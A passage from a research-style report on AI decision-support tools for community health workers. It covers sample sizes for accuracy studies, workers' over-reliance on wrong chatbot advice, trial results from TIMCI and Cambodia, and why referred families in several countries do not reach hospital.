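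| Margin of error | Confirmed cases | Children needed at 1% prevalence | Children needed at 0.3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points either way | 35 | 3,500 | 11,700 |
| 5 points either way | 138 | 13,800 | 46,000 |
| 3 points either way | 384 | 38,400 | 128,000 |

An Ethiopian health post that sees 16 sick children a month would take about 240 years to see 46,000. A study could instead use 240 posts for a year, but every child would need the confirming test, including the tens of thousands the tool did not flag. Testing only the flagged children would bring back verification bias. To find out whether the tool works equally well in infants or in children with malnutrition, the study would need another 138 cases in each group.

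Small studies can make a tool look safer than it is. A pilot with 1,000 children at the same prevalence would include about three with the condition. If the tool flagged all three, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, but the result would be consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 29%.

Researchers often get round the problem by collecting cases where they are common, such as in a hospital, and comparing them with a sample of healthy people. Scott and colleagues used a version of this design with 501 people with tuberculosis from five community studies and 938 of the people without it, which was far cheaper than scoring everyone. Their cases came from community screening and included many people without symptoms, so they resembled the people a programme would want to find. Hospital patients are usually sicker, so a tool will find them more easily. In an analysis that Chen and colleagues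 cite, the sensitivity of three CAD products was 12 to 17 percentage points lower for people with too few bacteria to see under a microscope than for people with visible bacteria. A cough classifier tested on children in hospital with severe pneumonia could lose a similar amount of sensitivity in a village, where the worker sees children earlier in the illness.

Most flags for a rare condition are wrong, as in the fast-breathing example. Suppose a tool meets WHO's minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity and screens for a condition that 0.3% of sick children have. At the same Ethiopian post, it would raise about 38 false alarms a year and correctly flag one child roughly every two years. Raising specificity to 98% would cut the false alarms to about four a year, but the tool would miss more cases. A study would need hundreds of confirmed cases to measure how many more.

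## How health workers use and misuse the tool's advice

A flag changes a patient's care only if the health worker acts on it. In the earlier example, referring everyone flagged by either the tool or the worker found 94 of 100 severely ill patients, including 34 flagged only by the tool and nine flagged only by the worker. A worker who ignored half of those 34 flags and dropped half of the nine referrals would refer only about 73 of the 100.

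Health workers can misuse a tool's output in three ways. False reassurance means letting a normal reading outweigh danger signs the worker can see. The reading may be accurate, as when a child who has just had convulsions has normal blood oxygen. Over-reliance means following incorrect output, and non-adherence means ignoring correct output.

### Normal readings in visibly ill children

A normal oxygen reading could falsely reassure a health worker, because it does little to rule out serious illness. *Hypoxaemia and risk of death among children* notes that children with readings of 90% to 93%, just above the cut-off for urgent referral, have considerably higher odds of dying. In Awasthi and colleagues' study in northern India, half of the 22 recorded deaths were among children with normal readings. Nobody seems to have tested for false reassurance by describing the same ill child to two groups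 of workers, giving only one group a normal reading, and comparing how many refer the child.

Clinical signs and oximeter readings also identify different children. *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, from a trial in India and Tanzania, notes that IMCI's clinical signs do not reliably detect low oxygen. A worker who dismisses a danger sign because the oxygen reading is normal will miss the children whom only the sign would have identified.

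According to *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the report of a Lancet Global Health commission, primary-care guidelines contain little information on how to use an oximeter or interpret its readings. Workers could also misinterpret the results of any narrow classifier. For example, a cough model that finds no pneumonia gives no information about dehydration or meningitis, but a worker may take "no illness detected" to mean that the child is well.

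### Following wrong advice

The best evidence on over-reliance among community health workers comes from rural Rajasthan, India. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) showed 61 workers mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with a chatbot. Each worker read a question and the chatbot's answer, then said whether she would follow it. Half the answers were deliberately wrong. Some questions had a clear answer in the protocol, such as when to give a newborn the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. Others were harder, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a clinic and her family objects.

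The researchers also kept the advice the same but varied who seemed to be giving it. The table shows the share of answers that workers said they would follow.

| Voice of the chatbot | Clear questions: right answers | Clear questions: wrong answers | Hard questions: right answers | Hard questions: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| "Most workers in your area do this" | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
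| A story about a fellow worker | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| The state health department | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |
| All four | 85% | 59% | 85% | 62% |

Workers could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. They were most easily misled by the version they liked best, which used the voice of a fellow worker. They preferred it in 53 of its 61 comparisons with the other versions, and preferred the health department's version in 11 comparisons.

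Wadhwa and colleagues think the official tone made workers stop and check. Another explanation is that a false claim about official rules is easier to catch, because workers had learned those rules and the researchers drew the questions from the government's training material. Workers can't check a story about what a colleague did, and the story might be true. If this explanation is right, the official tone would protect workers less on questions their training never covered, where they most need help.

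The differences between voices are large, but the percentage for each voice is based on only 11 to 21 answers. The workers also saw still images, had no patient in front of them, and got wrong answers far more often than they would from a usable tool.

Expertise reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A community health worker whose tool has been right about easy cases for weeks is in a similar position, with much less training than a radiologist.

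Showing sources may not solve the problem either. Ren kept the guideline passages in MAM-AI so that nurses could check its answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this kind of checking with 46 dermatology doctors. The doctors answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

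When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model's answer, but in only eight of 23 if one did. The doctors themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so those already inclined to believe the model's answer may have rated its sources more favorably. Even so, a citation protects only readers who can tell when it doesn't support the answer, and specialists often could not.

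### Ignoring right advice

Workers also reject good advice. In Rajasthan, they rejected 15% of the tool's correct answers to clear questions. A trial in Cambodia shows how this can affect a whole programme.

*Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* (Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 30 health centres to use a decision-support algorithm or carry on as usual. The trial enrolled 4,752 patients aged one and over with a fever. The algorithm was meant to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use. It combined the clinical assessment with a pulse oximeter reading and a blood test for C-reactive protein, which tends to be higher in bacterial infections.

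Staff prescribed antibiotics to 56.1% of patients in the centres with the algorithm and 60.5% in the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.64 (confidence interval 0.20 to 1.99), so the trial's result is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in prescribing. Among patients for whom the algorithm did not recommend antibiotics, 45.6% got them anyway.

These figures suggest how far the algorithm might have cut prescribing. If staff used it for every patient and always gave antibiotics when it recommended them, it must have recommended them for about 19% of patients to produce the overall prescribing rate of 56.1% (19% plus 45.6% of the other 81% is about 56%). Full adherence would then have cut prescribing to about a third of the rate in the ordinary centres. If staff sometimes withheld recommended antibiotics, the algorithm must have recommended them more often, and the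 possible cut would be smaller.

The trial can't show which of the extra prescriptions were mistakes. Nearly all patients (94.3%) reported a full recovery within a week, and staff referred only 2.0% to hospital, so the prescribing choice probably made little difference to most of them. Wynberg and colleagues recommend better training, closer adaptation to the local health sector and more involvement of frontline staff. The trial studied health-centre staff, and community health workers might behave differently.

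Adherence helps only if workers follow the right advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 health workers who received feedback from a large language model at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The workers had a three-year diploma, far more training than most community health workers. For each of 660 patients, the worker wrote a care plan, read the model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans. For 491 patients, the doctor could not tell which plan was the revised one.

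The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Following a recommendation was about as likely to move the worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. The researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as possibly wrong and adopt only what they agreed with, so such a warning is a weak safeguard. Workers changed prescriptions in 54% of their notes and said the feedback was helpful, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

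### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most important safeguard is to ask about danger signs before the model runs. If the worker records one, the app tells them to refer the patient and produces no score, so the worker never has a normal result to weigh against the sign. *Increasing the pneumonia treatment coverage among children under 5 years old*, the plan for a study in Malawi, applies the same principle to pulse oximetry. Community health workers there treat an oxygen saturation below 90% as a danger sign and refer the child. Only children at 90% or above can join the group treated in the community.

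The evidence for such rules is indirect. The software tested in Tanzania and Somalia led clinic staff to check more signs, but that does not show what happens when a classifier's result conflicts with a sign. A rule also works only if the worker looks for the sign, records it and then acts. In the Ugandan registers, more than a fifth of the children with a recorded danger sign had no recorded referral.

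An app can answer "uncertain, refer" for scores near the threshold, which in effect lowers the threshold. In Sung and colleagues' Ugandan tuberculosis data, treating scores from 0.1 to 0.49 as uncertain would have added 55 cases to the 327 with higher scores, but it would also have sent 4,587 more people for testing, or about 83 for each extra case. That ratio would be lower for a common illness. Where it is this high, a repeat measurement or an early return visit may be a better response to an uncertain score than a full referral.

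The tool's advice is probably safer worded as an instruction than as a percentage. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites research in which Indian community health workers often assumed that AI was infallible and widely misread even simple visual explanations of its predictions. No field test has yet shown whether workers follow an "uncertain, refer" message.

A scheduled return visit gives the programme a second chance to find a patient whom both the worker and the tool missed. In iCCM, the worker checks on the child after three days. This visit matters more when a tool reduces referrals, because fewer referrals are a benefit only if the patients who stay at home recover, and the visit is one of the few ways to find out. In Rwanda, community health workers used a smartphone tool that guided them through symptom checks and the decision to treat or refer, and referrals fell by about 24%,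 according to CHW Central (2026), an online library on community health work. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* (2026) presents the tool as a way to reduce pressure on clinics, but adds that workers need close follow-up to notice patients who get worse.

Plain wording in the worker's own language makes advice easier to follow, even when the advice is wrong. One worker in Rajasthan found the health department's version too formal, saying that in the field "you don't want long, hard to read paragraphs". But the friendliest version led workers to accept nearly every wrong answer. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot's voice to suit the situation. A simpler option would be to use short sentences that name the official guideline and leave out stories about colleagues, though their experiment did not test this.

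### Answers to Rwandan workers' questions

The largest test of language models on community health workers' own questions comes from Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 workers in four districts to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda. Nurses rejected about a fifth of the recordings, which left 5,609 questions. Local doctors and nurses answered most of these, as did five language models. Senior clinicians then scored the answers to 506 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omissions, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

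| Model | Average score in English |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

All five models scored higher than the local clinicians on every criterion, with Gemini-2 ahead by an average of 0.83 points. On 105 questions in Kinyarwanda, four models' scores fell by an average of 0.15 points but stayed above the clinicians'. Meditron-70B, a model trained on medical text, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda, so a good score in English does not guarantee that a model works in another language. Models small enough to run on a phone also need testing in the language health workers will use.

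The test favoured the models in some ways. The clinicians' short answers scored well for leaving out irrelevant material (4.02 for doctors) but poorly for omissions (3.38), and the raters seem to have preferred longer, more structured answers. In practice, a doctor on the phone could ask the worker for more details. Ordinary questions would also be less complete than those in the test, because the researchers had trained the workers to include everything an expert would need and the nurses removed questions that fell short.

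In the Nigerian study, academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the plans revised with the model's help, while the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no difference. The Rwandan scores call for similar caution because they are also based on written answers, a weakness that newer models would not remove.

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a follow-up study in Rwanda that records 800 real consultations by 100 community health workers in two districts. Software transcribes each recording and translates it into English, and GPT-4 uses the text to produce a referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a care plan. Panels of three doctors then judge whether the worker's and the model's referral decisions were appropriate. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an improvement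 of 15 to 20 percentage points. Recruitment began in July 2025 and the results were due late that year, but they do not appear to have been published yet.

The forthcoming results will have limits. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* explains that the workers never see the model's output. This protects patients, but it means the study can't measure over-reliance or non-adherence. The plan also excludes emergencies, in which a missed referral does the most harm. Transcripts contain only what was said aloud, so if a worker sees a child's chest pulling inward and doesn't mention it, neither the model nor the panel will have that information. A second analysis will partly make up for this by adding the patient's condition after five or 14 days.

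### Why agreement with workers is not accuracy

*Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a pilot of an AI system for tracking fevers in four Ugandan districts. The system agreed closely with the judgements of Village Health Teams, Uganda's community health workers. This agreement helps predict whether workers will accept the system, but it does not show that either the system or the workers were right.

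Outside experts can check how accurately health workers record malaria test results by rereading the tests. *Characteristics of healthcare workers and health facilities associated with inaccurate recording* compares the results that health-facility staff wrote in their registers with an external panel's reading of the same tests. In Uganda the two matched for 90.9% of 37,137 tests. Of the tests the panel read as negative or invalid, staff had recorded 2,698, about one in six, as positive.

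An AI model that read every test exactly as the panel did would agree with the staff only 90.9% of the time, while one that copied all of the staff's mistakes would agree with them 100% of the time and still wrongly diagnose thousands of people with malaria.

Agreement is also easy to achieve when few patients are seriously ill. A program that never detected a danger sign would agree with the Ugandan registers on nearly 99% of visits and miss every child who needed urgent care.

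To measure accuracy, a pilot needs an independent reference, such as a laboratory test or a second examination by a clinician. It should check a random sample of all patients, including those on whom the worker and the system agree, because both can make the same mistake. This is easier when the tool reads images, which experts can reread later. For example, Medic (2025), a nonprofit that makes software for community health workers, announced a project in Kenya and Uganda in which AI reads photographs of malaria tests. A clinician checking a tool that assesses feverish children would have to re-examine each child soon after the visit, before the illness changes.

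### Workload and chatbots on workers' own phones

Last Mile Health, a nonprofit that supports community health programmes in Africa, describes a survey by the Community Health Impact Coalition of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries. Eighty percent said they used AI tools in their daily work, and half had received very brief training or none. One in six did not feel confident about when to question or override the AI. The Rajasthan results suggest that more than one in six struggle with this, since workers there accepted most wrong answers.

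The survey probably overstates use among community health workers, because those with smartphones and good connections are easier to reach. The summary also does not separate tools supplied by a programme from general chatbots. Miller's mapping lists only 44 programmes, many of them small pilots, so general chatbots on workers' own phones probably account for much of the use.

Workers have good reasons to ask a chatbot. One worker in Rajasthan typed 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100. When she asked her supervisor how to correct it, he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. Others said they would rather ask a friendly chatbot than a doctor about menstruation or family planning.

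General chatbots are not reliable at triage. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 200 invented fever cases, modelled on 1,200 real patient visits in Oyo State, Nigeria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the correct triage category in 67.5% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a clinic computer, did so in 39.0%. Newer models may do better, but a health worker with an old phone and a free account may not be using one.

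A programme's own tool also takes time from the worker's other tasks. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) reports that AI for tuberculosis screening and newborn checks is reaching villages where health workers are already stretched, and that expanding it depends on fitting it into their routines. If an app asks for the same details as an existing form, workers may skip it or enter answers from memory after the visit. In the second case, the model's advice depends on the worker's memory and comes too late to change the referral.

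In Ethiopia, Last Mile Health and the health ministry run HEP Assist, a call centre where clinical supervisors use an AI tool based on the ministry's protocols to talk health workers through difficult cases. By March 2026, more than 650 workers had used it in over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports that 90% were resolved, meaning that the worker got the guidance they asked for, but this figure does not measure how often the guidance was right. The next step is to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 workers, which would remove the supervisor who can now catch a wrong answer before it reaches them.

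## What happens after a referral

A supervisor on the phone can help a worker decide to refer a child, but the child still has to reach a hospital with a bed, drugs and oxygen. The largest study of these later steps is TIMCI (Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness), a project that gave pulse oximeters and decision-support software to primary-care clinics in India, Tanzania, Kenya and Senegal.

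The users in TIMCI were clinic staff, not community health workers. They compared each oximeter reading with a fixed cut-off, and the software followed fixed rules, so TIMCI did not test a learned classifier. The results still matter for AI tools, because a child whom a classifier flags depends on the same referral system as a child with a low oximeter reading.

### The trial in India and Tanzania

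*Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* reports a trial that randomly assigned 172 government clinics, 106 in India and 66 in Tanzania. In India, half the clinics received pulse oximeters and half carried on as usual. Tanzania had a third group that received both oximeters and decision support software. Staff in all the clinics had refresher training in IMCI, so that a difference in training would not explain a difference between the groups.

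The trial enrolled 157,677 sick children under five between March 2022 and April 2023. Indian staff were supposed to measure every child's blood oxygen. Tanzanian staff were supposed to measure it in all babies under two months, and in older children with a cough, difficulty breathing or a moderate or severe illness. Staff used the usual 90% cut-off for urgent referral. Researchers contacted caregivers 7 and 28 days later to ask how the child was and whether they had been to hospital.

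The trial had two main outcomes. The first was severe complications, defined as death, hospital admission more than 24 hours after the clinic visit, or admission without a referral, all within seven days. The second was hospital admission within 24 hours after a referral. If the tools helped staff find severely ill children sooner, severe complications would fall and prompt admissions would rise.

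Staff used the tools much more in India than in Tanzania. They recorded an oxygen reading for 94.5% of Indian children aged 2–59 months and 48.0% of the Tanzanian children who should have had one. The figure across both countries was 71%. Tanzanian clinics with the software used it in about 75% of consultations, but they took slightly fewer oxygen readings than clinics with oximeters alone. Tanzanian staff recorded a reading for only about a third of babies under two months.

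| | Ordinary care | Oximeter | Oximeter and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Children aged 2–59 months** | 54,318 | 56,968 | 36,805 |
| Severe complications | 77 (0.1%) | 143 (0.3%) | 128 (0.3%) |
| Prompt admissions after referral | 12 | 22 | 32 |
| **Babies aged 1–59 days** | 3,188 | 4,012 | 2,386 |
| Severe complications | 16 (0.5%) | 27 (0.7%) | 21 (0.9%) |
| Prompt admissions after referral | 0 | 9 | 6 |

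Neither prompt admissions nor severe complications improved with the tools. Prompt admissions were slightly more common, but so rare that the differences could be chance. Severe complications rose slightly among children aged 2–59 months in the oximeter clinics, by about one per 1,000 (confidence interval 0 to 2 per 1,000). The rises in the software clinics and among babies were not statistically significant.

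The researchers had expected about 1.1% of children to have severe complications and 1.5% to have a prompt admission. Both were far less common, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit for babies. Among older children in the oximeter clinics, the confidence interval almost rules out a reduction in severe complications.

Most of the extra complications were admissions without a referral, and the researchers suggest several reasons for them. Staff who recognise a severe illness give one dose of medicine and refer the child. If the family never goes, the child may get less treatment than if staff had missed the severity and given a full course of tablets. Normal oxygen readings may also have falsely reassured staff about children with danger signs. The researchers think it less likely that the devices caused delays or crowded out other checks.

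The rise could also come from poor records. If a nurse advises a referral but does not record it, perhaps because the family refuses immediately, and the family later takes the child to hospital anyway, this counts as a severe complication in the trial. Clinics with the tools referred more children, so they probably had more unrecorded referrals too. It is harder to support the explanation that their children were sicker at the start. In India, caregivers reported a danger sign in 4.1% of children at ordinary clinics and 1.4% at oximeter clinics, which should have made the ordinary clinics' results look worse.

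### Where the children were lost

The trial followed children who needed urgent referral based on their oxygen reading. The table shows how many remained at each step. The last column gives the results from Kenya and Senegal.

| | Oximeter, babies 1–59 days | Oximeter, 2–59 months | Oximeter and software, 2–59 months | Kenya and Senegal, 2–59 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that called for referral | 20 | 170 | 93 | 246 |
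| Referred | 11 | 30 | 46 | 28 |
| Reached hospital | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Admitted | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Recorded as given oxygen | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not known |

Of the 170 older children with low oxygen in the oximeter clinics, 140 had no recorded referral, 21 were referred but did not reach a hospital, and five reached one but were not admitted. Only one child has a record of receiving oxygen. Some families may have refused a referral that staff then left out of the notes, so the number who were never offered one is probably below 140. Severe complications followed in 5.3% of children with readings below 90%, compared with 0.3% of those with normal readings.

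The software seems to have made staff more willing to refer. In Tanzania, staff with both the software and the oximeter referred 46 of 93 children aged two months or older with low oxygen, compared with 16 of 91 in clinics with only the oximeter. In both groups, about one in five referred families reached a hospital. The numbers are small. Clinics with the software also referred eight babies under two months for low oxygen, and none of them reached a hospital.

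The project used a weaker design in Kenya and Senegal, where *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* compares children seen before and after clinics received both tools, 50,580 in total. Urgent referrals did not increase. Health workers in Senegal went on strike two weeks after the tools arrived, which probably reduced referrals there. The researchers had seven-day outcomes for only 70% of children.

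Staff did prescribe antibiotics less often after the tools arrived. The prescribing rate for children aged 2–59 months fell by about 22 percentage points from 74.9%, while caregivers' reports of recovery stayed at around 90%. Families did not have to travel for this benefit. However, these figures come from a before-and-after comparison, which cannot rule out other causes, and the trial in Tanzania found no significant fall in prescribing.

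### The cascade as a product

If each step depends only on the one before it, multiplying the steps gives the share of severely ill children who are admitted:

admitted = measured × sensitivity × referred × arrived × admitted on arrival

The table shows what would happen at each step to 1,000 severely ill children if a classifier with 80% sensitivity replaced the oximeter's cut-off. The first version uses TIMCI's figures for children aged 2–59 months in the oximeter clinics. The second uses referral figures from an Ethiopian study of severe pneumonia that the TIMCI researchers cite, in which staff referred 78% of the children and 53% of those families completed the referral.

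| Step | TIMCI figures | Children left | Ethiopian referral figures | Children left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take a measurement | 71% | 710 | 71% | 710 |
| The classifier flags the child | 80% | 568 | 80% | 568 |
| Staff refer the child | 17.6% | 100 | 78% | 443 |
| The family reaches the hospital | 30% | 30 | 53% | 235 |
| The hospital admits the child | 4 of 9 | 13 | 4 of 9 | 104 |

A better model helps much more where referral already works. With the TIMCI figures, raising the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 95% would lift admissions from about 13 to 16 per 1,000, and even a perfect classifier would lift them only to 17. With the Ethiopian figures, the same improvement would lift admissions from about 104 to 124 per 1,000, a gain nearly eight times as large.

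By the same calculation, a programme could gain more by getting staff to refer more flagged children than by getting more referred families to arrive. Starting from the TIMCI figures and 80% sensitivity, there would be about 59 admissions if staff referred 78% of flagged children and nothing else changed. There would be about 24 if the only change were that 53% of referred families arrived.

These figures hold only if staff measure severely ill children as often as other children and respond to a classifier's flag as they did to a low oxygen reading. The hospital's admission rate comes from only nine children, so the true rate could be from about 14% to 79%. Admission also doesn't guarantee effective treatment, as the single record of oxygen shows.

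The assumption most likely to be wrong is that staff would refer the extra children found by a better classifier as often as the rest. In a Malawian study cited by the TIMCI researchers, staff referred 84% of children with severe pneumonia who had both low oxygen and other severe signs, 42% of those with only the other severe signs, and 27% of those with only low oxygen. A more sensitive classifier mostly adds children who do not look very ill, so the estimated gain from 13 to 16 is probably too high.

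### How many families complete a referral

Referral completion, the share of referred patients who reach the facility, is often much higher than TIMCI's 30%. *A systematic review of community-to-facility neonatal referral completion rates* (Kozuki, Guenther and colleagues, 2015) includes eight studies of sick newborns in Africa and Asia, in which completion ranged from 34% to 97%, with a median of 74%. *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria* (Smith Paintain, Willey and colleagues, 2014) reports a median of 67% across six African studies.

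Jarolimova, Baguma and colleagues (2018) checked families' accounts against clinic records in a more recent Ugandan study, *Completion of community health worker initiated patient referrals*. They asked community health workers in eight villages to send a text message whenever they referred a child. A researcher visited the family two to three weeks later and looked for the child in the health centre's registers. Of 136 children, 102 (75%) had been to the health centre, and 121 (89%) had received some further care, including from private clinics and drug shops. The researcher found 90% of the reported health centre visits in the registers.

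The Ugandan families usually had to reach a local health centre, while the TIMCI families had to get from a clinic to a hospital. A severely ill child whom a community health worker finds at home may need to make both journeys. If 100 such children were referred and 75 reached the clinic, and clinic staff and families then acted as they did in TIMCI, only about four would reach a hospital, even if staff measured every child's oxygen level and found it low.

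Reported referral completion rates are hard to compare because researchers define completion differently. In some of the newborn studies, any visit to a facility in the first 28 days of life counted as a completed referral, although a newborn with an infection may need treatment within hours. In one South African study, 24% of mothers arrived within an hour of the referral, and 63% took more than 12 hours. In one Bangladeshi study, 34% of referred newborns reached a qualified provider, but another 43% received antibiotics at home from the community health worker.

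Referral completion may also be high because workers refer only the families they expect to go. Smith Paintain and colleagues describe a study in Mali in which community health workers wrote formal referrals for those families and gave the others only spoken advice. In Uganda and Kenya, workers avoided some referrals to spare families costs they could not afford.

A smaller share of referrals may be completed when a tool makes workers refer more people. In the newborn studies, when workers referred fewer than one baby in ten, usually more than 90% of the referred families went. In a Nepali study, workers referred 60% of newborns, mostly for skin or cord infections, and 48% of the referred families went. A sensitive classifier with many false alarms could also lower completion, particularly among families who have already made a needless journey.

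### Why families do not go

Cost is one reason families don't complete referrals, and it includes more than the hospital's fees. Kozuki and colleagues cite a study in Lucknow, India, where a newborn's hospital stay cost an average of 4,993 rupees, while the average monthly income was 2,804 rupees. In a Pakistani study, transport and medical care were free, but referral completion was still very low. Two-thirds of the mothers mentioned other costs of a hospital stay, and 45% said there was nowhere suitable for the people accompanying the baby.

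Distance also affects whether families complete referrals, but nearby villages do not always have higher completion. In Ghana, most families completed referrals to the main hospital if they lived within 20 km, and far fewer did beyond that. In the Ugandan study, the village with the lowest completion (33%) was one of the nearest to the health centre. It lay on a main road to a larger town and a private clinic, so families had other places to go. Completion was also lower at weekends, when caregivers doubted that the health centre would have enough staff.

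The mother often cannot decide alone. In the Pakistani study, 65% of mothers said the father or older relatives had not given permission. In a Bangladeshi study, about a quarter of the families who refused referral had nobody to accompany the mother and baby. In Nepal, families completed 54% of referrals for newborn boys and 41% for girls.

Families also judge for themselves how ill the child is. In Ghana, 21% of families who did not go thought the baby was not severely ill, and 18% were waiting for the baby to improve. Bangladeshi families completed 76% of referrals for a weak or absent cry but only 52% for low body temperature, which predicts death at least as well. This is a particular problem for AI tools, which are mainly meant to find illnesses that are hard to see. A worker may have to use a number on a phone to persuade a family to spend several weeks' income on a referral.

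Some families have good reason to distrust the hospital. Maya families in Guatemala describe discrimination, and few hospital staff speak their language, Kaqchikel. *Lay Midwives* (Juarez, Austad and Rohloff, 2019) describes how a midwife, Doña Clarita, persuaded a woman with a stalled labour to go to hospital, where the doctors told the woman that the midwife was trying to kill her. A midwife who expects to be blamed may hesitate to refer the next patient.

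### The midwives' trial and programme in Guatemala

The project that developed the Doppler quality gate also tested whether a phone app could help Guatemalan midwives refer more women. In *mHealth intervention to improve the continuum of maternal and perinatal care*, Martinez, Coyote Ixen and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 44 midwives around the town of Tecpán. Twenty-three began using the app immediately. The other 21 first used a laminated card with the same pictures of warning signs and an emergency phone number, then switched to the app after seven months. The analysis covered 799 pregnancies.

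The app led the midwife through the pictures with spoken prompts, and she could add readings from a blood-pressure cuff, a pulse oximeter and a fetal Doppler. Some warning signs triggered an immediate call to a medical team. Readings outside fixed limits, such as an upper blood pressure of 140 or more, triggered a text message to the team. The team arranged transport if the woman needed to go to hospital.

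The app's advice came entirely from the checklist and the fixed limits, so the trial did not test a learned model. The neural network that Motie-Shirazi and colleagues built to check Doppler recordings came later, as did a parallel project that aims to predict pre-eclampsia and poor fetal growth from the same kind of recording.

Over the first seven months, midwives with the app made a median of 33 emergency referrals per 100 births a month, compared with 20 for those with the card. When the card group switched to the app, its median rose to 34. The initial difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but not in an analysis that adjusted for the season and for repeated results from the same midwife. The app group also found high blood pressure disorders in more pregnancies (15 of 425, compared with 4 of 374). The blood-pressure cuff probably accounts for much of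 this difference, because midwives in the area do not usually measure blood pressure.

In both groups, more than 90% of referrals ended in hospital care. The same medical team helped both groups, so its support is a more likely reason for the high rate than the app. Families who did not go mostly lacked a relative's permission, feared the hospital or did not think the problem was an emergency. Only three had trouble with transport or communication. The trial was too small to show whether the app saved lives.

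#### Newborn referrals

Since 2024, the same organisation, Maya Health Alliance, has trained neonatal technicians, who are specialised community health workers, to visit newborns at home. Their app works offline. It checks the baby's weight and temperature against set limits, without a learned model, and gives advice when the technician records a danger sign.

The programme has published conflicting figures on referral completion. A conference poster by Venzor Strader, Castro and colleagues gives 67% for routine referrals and 9% for emergencies. The full report, *Integrating Indigenous Maya practices and digital health tools to improve outcomes* (Venzor Strader, Castro Aragón and colleagues, 2025), gives 63% and 77%. Neither gives the number of babies used to calculate these percentages. The report puts the emergency referral rate at 4%, which would be about 11 of the 270 newborns visited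 by March 2025, so a few families could change the emergency completion rate greatly. The 9% might also reflect a different definition or a mistake on the poster, so it is weak evidence that families ignore emergency referrals.

The report is clearer about why families refuse. Many fear separation from the baby, since local custom keeps mother and newborn together at home, and others remember bad treatment at the hospital. The team responded by lowering the birth weight below which it refers a baby, visiting small babies more often, and teaching parents how to feed them. Technicians also treat minor problems such as oral thrush at home. Deaths around birth have not fallen so far. The programme counted 26.2 per 1,000 births, up from 24.4 before it began, and the team attributes the rise largely to better counting. Hospitals in the area also recorded more stillbirths in 2024.

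### A first dose before the journey

A health worker can give some treatment before a child leaves for hospital. A child with severe malaria may be unable to swallow tablets and may die before reaching a clinic that can give injections. The worker can insert a capsule of artesunate, a fast-acting malaria drug, into the child's rectum. In a placebo-controlled trial published in 2009, this roughly halved deaths and permanent disability among patients who had not reached a clinic after six hours.

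The CARAMAL project (Community Access to Rectal Artesunate for Malaria) studied what happened when the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria and Uganda introduced rectal artesunate through their ordinary health services. It followed 6,286 children under five with signs of severe malaria, before and after the drug arrived. Hetzel, Okitawutshu and colleagues published the main results in 2022.

| Country | Children given the drug after it arrived | Deaths before | Deaths after |
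|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 88% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Nigeria | 52% | 4.2% | 16.1% |
| Uganda | 70% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Survival did not improve in any of the three countries. Hetzel and colleagues concluded that the drug was unlikely to reduce deaths unless referral and hospital care improved. Many children who reached a hospital did not get the full course of tablets that should follow the injections.

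Other malaria researchers objected that an observational study should not outweigh a randomised trial. Workers may have given the drug to the sickest children, who were more likely to die anyway, and the children who joined the study after the drug arrived may have differed from those who joined before. The Nigerian death rate nearly quadrupled although only about half of the children received the drug, which suggests that something else changed. The critics also warned that withholding a drug with proven benefits would lead to deaths.

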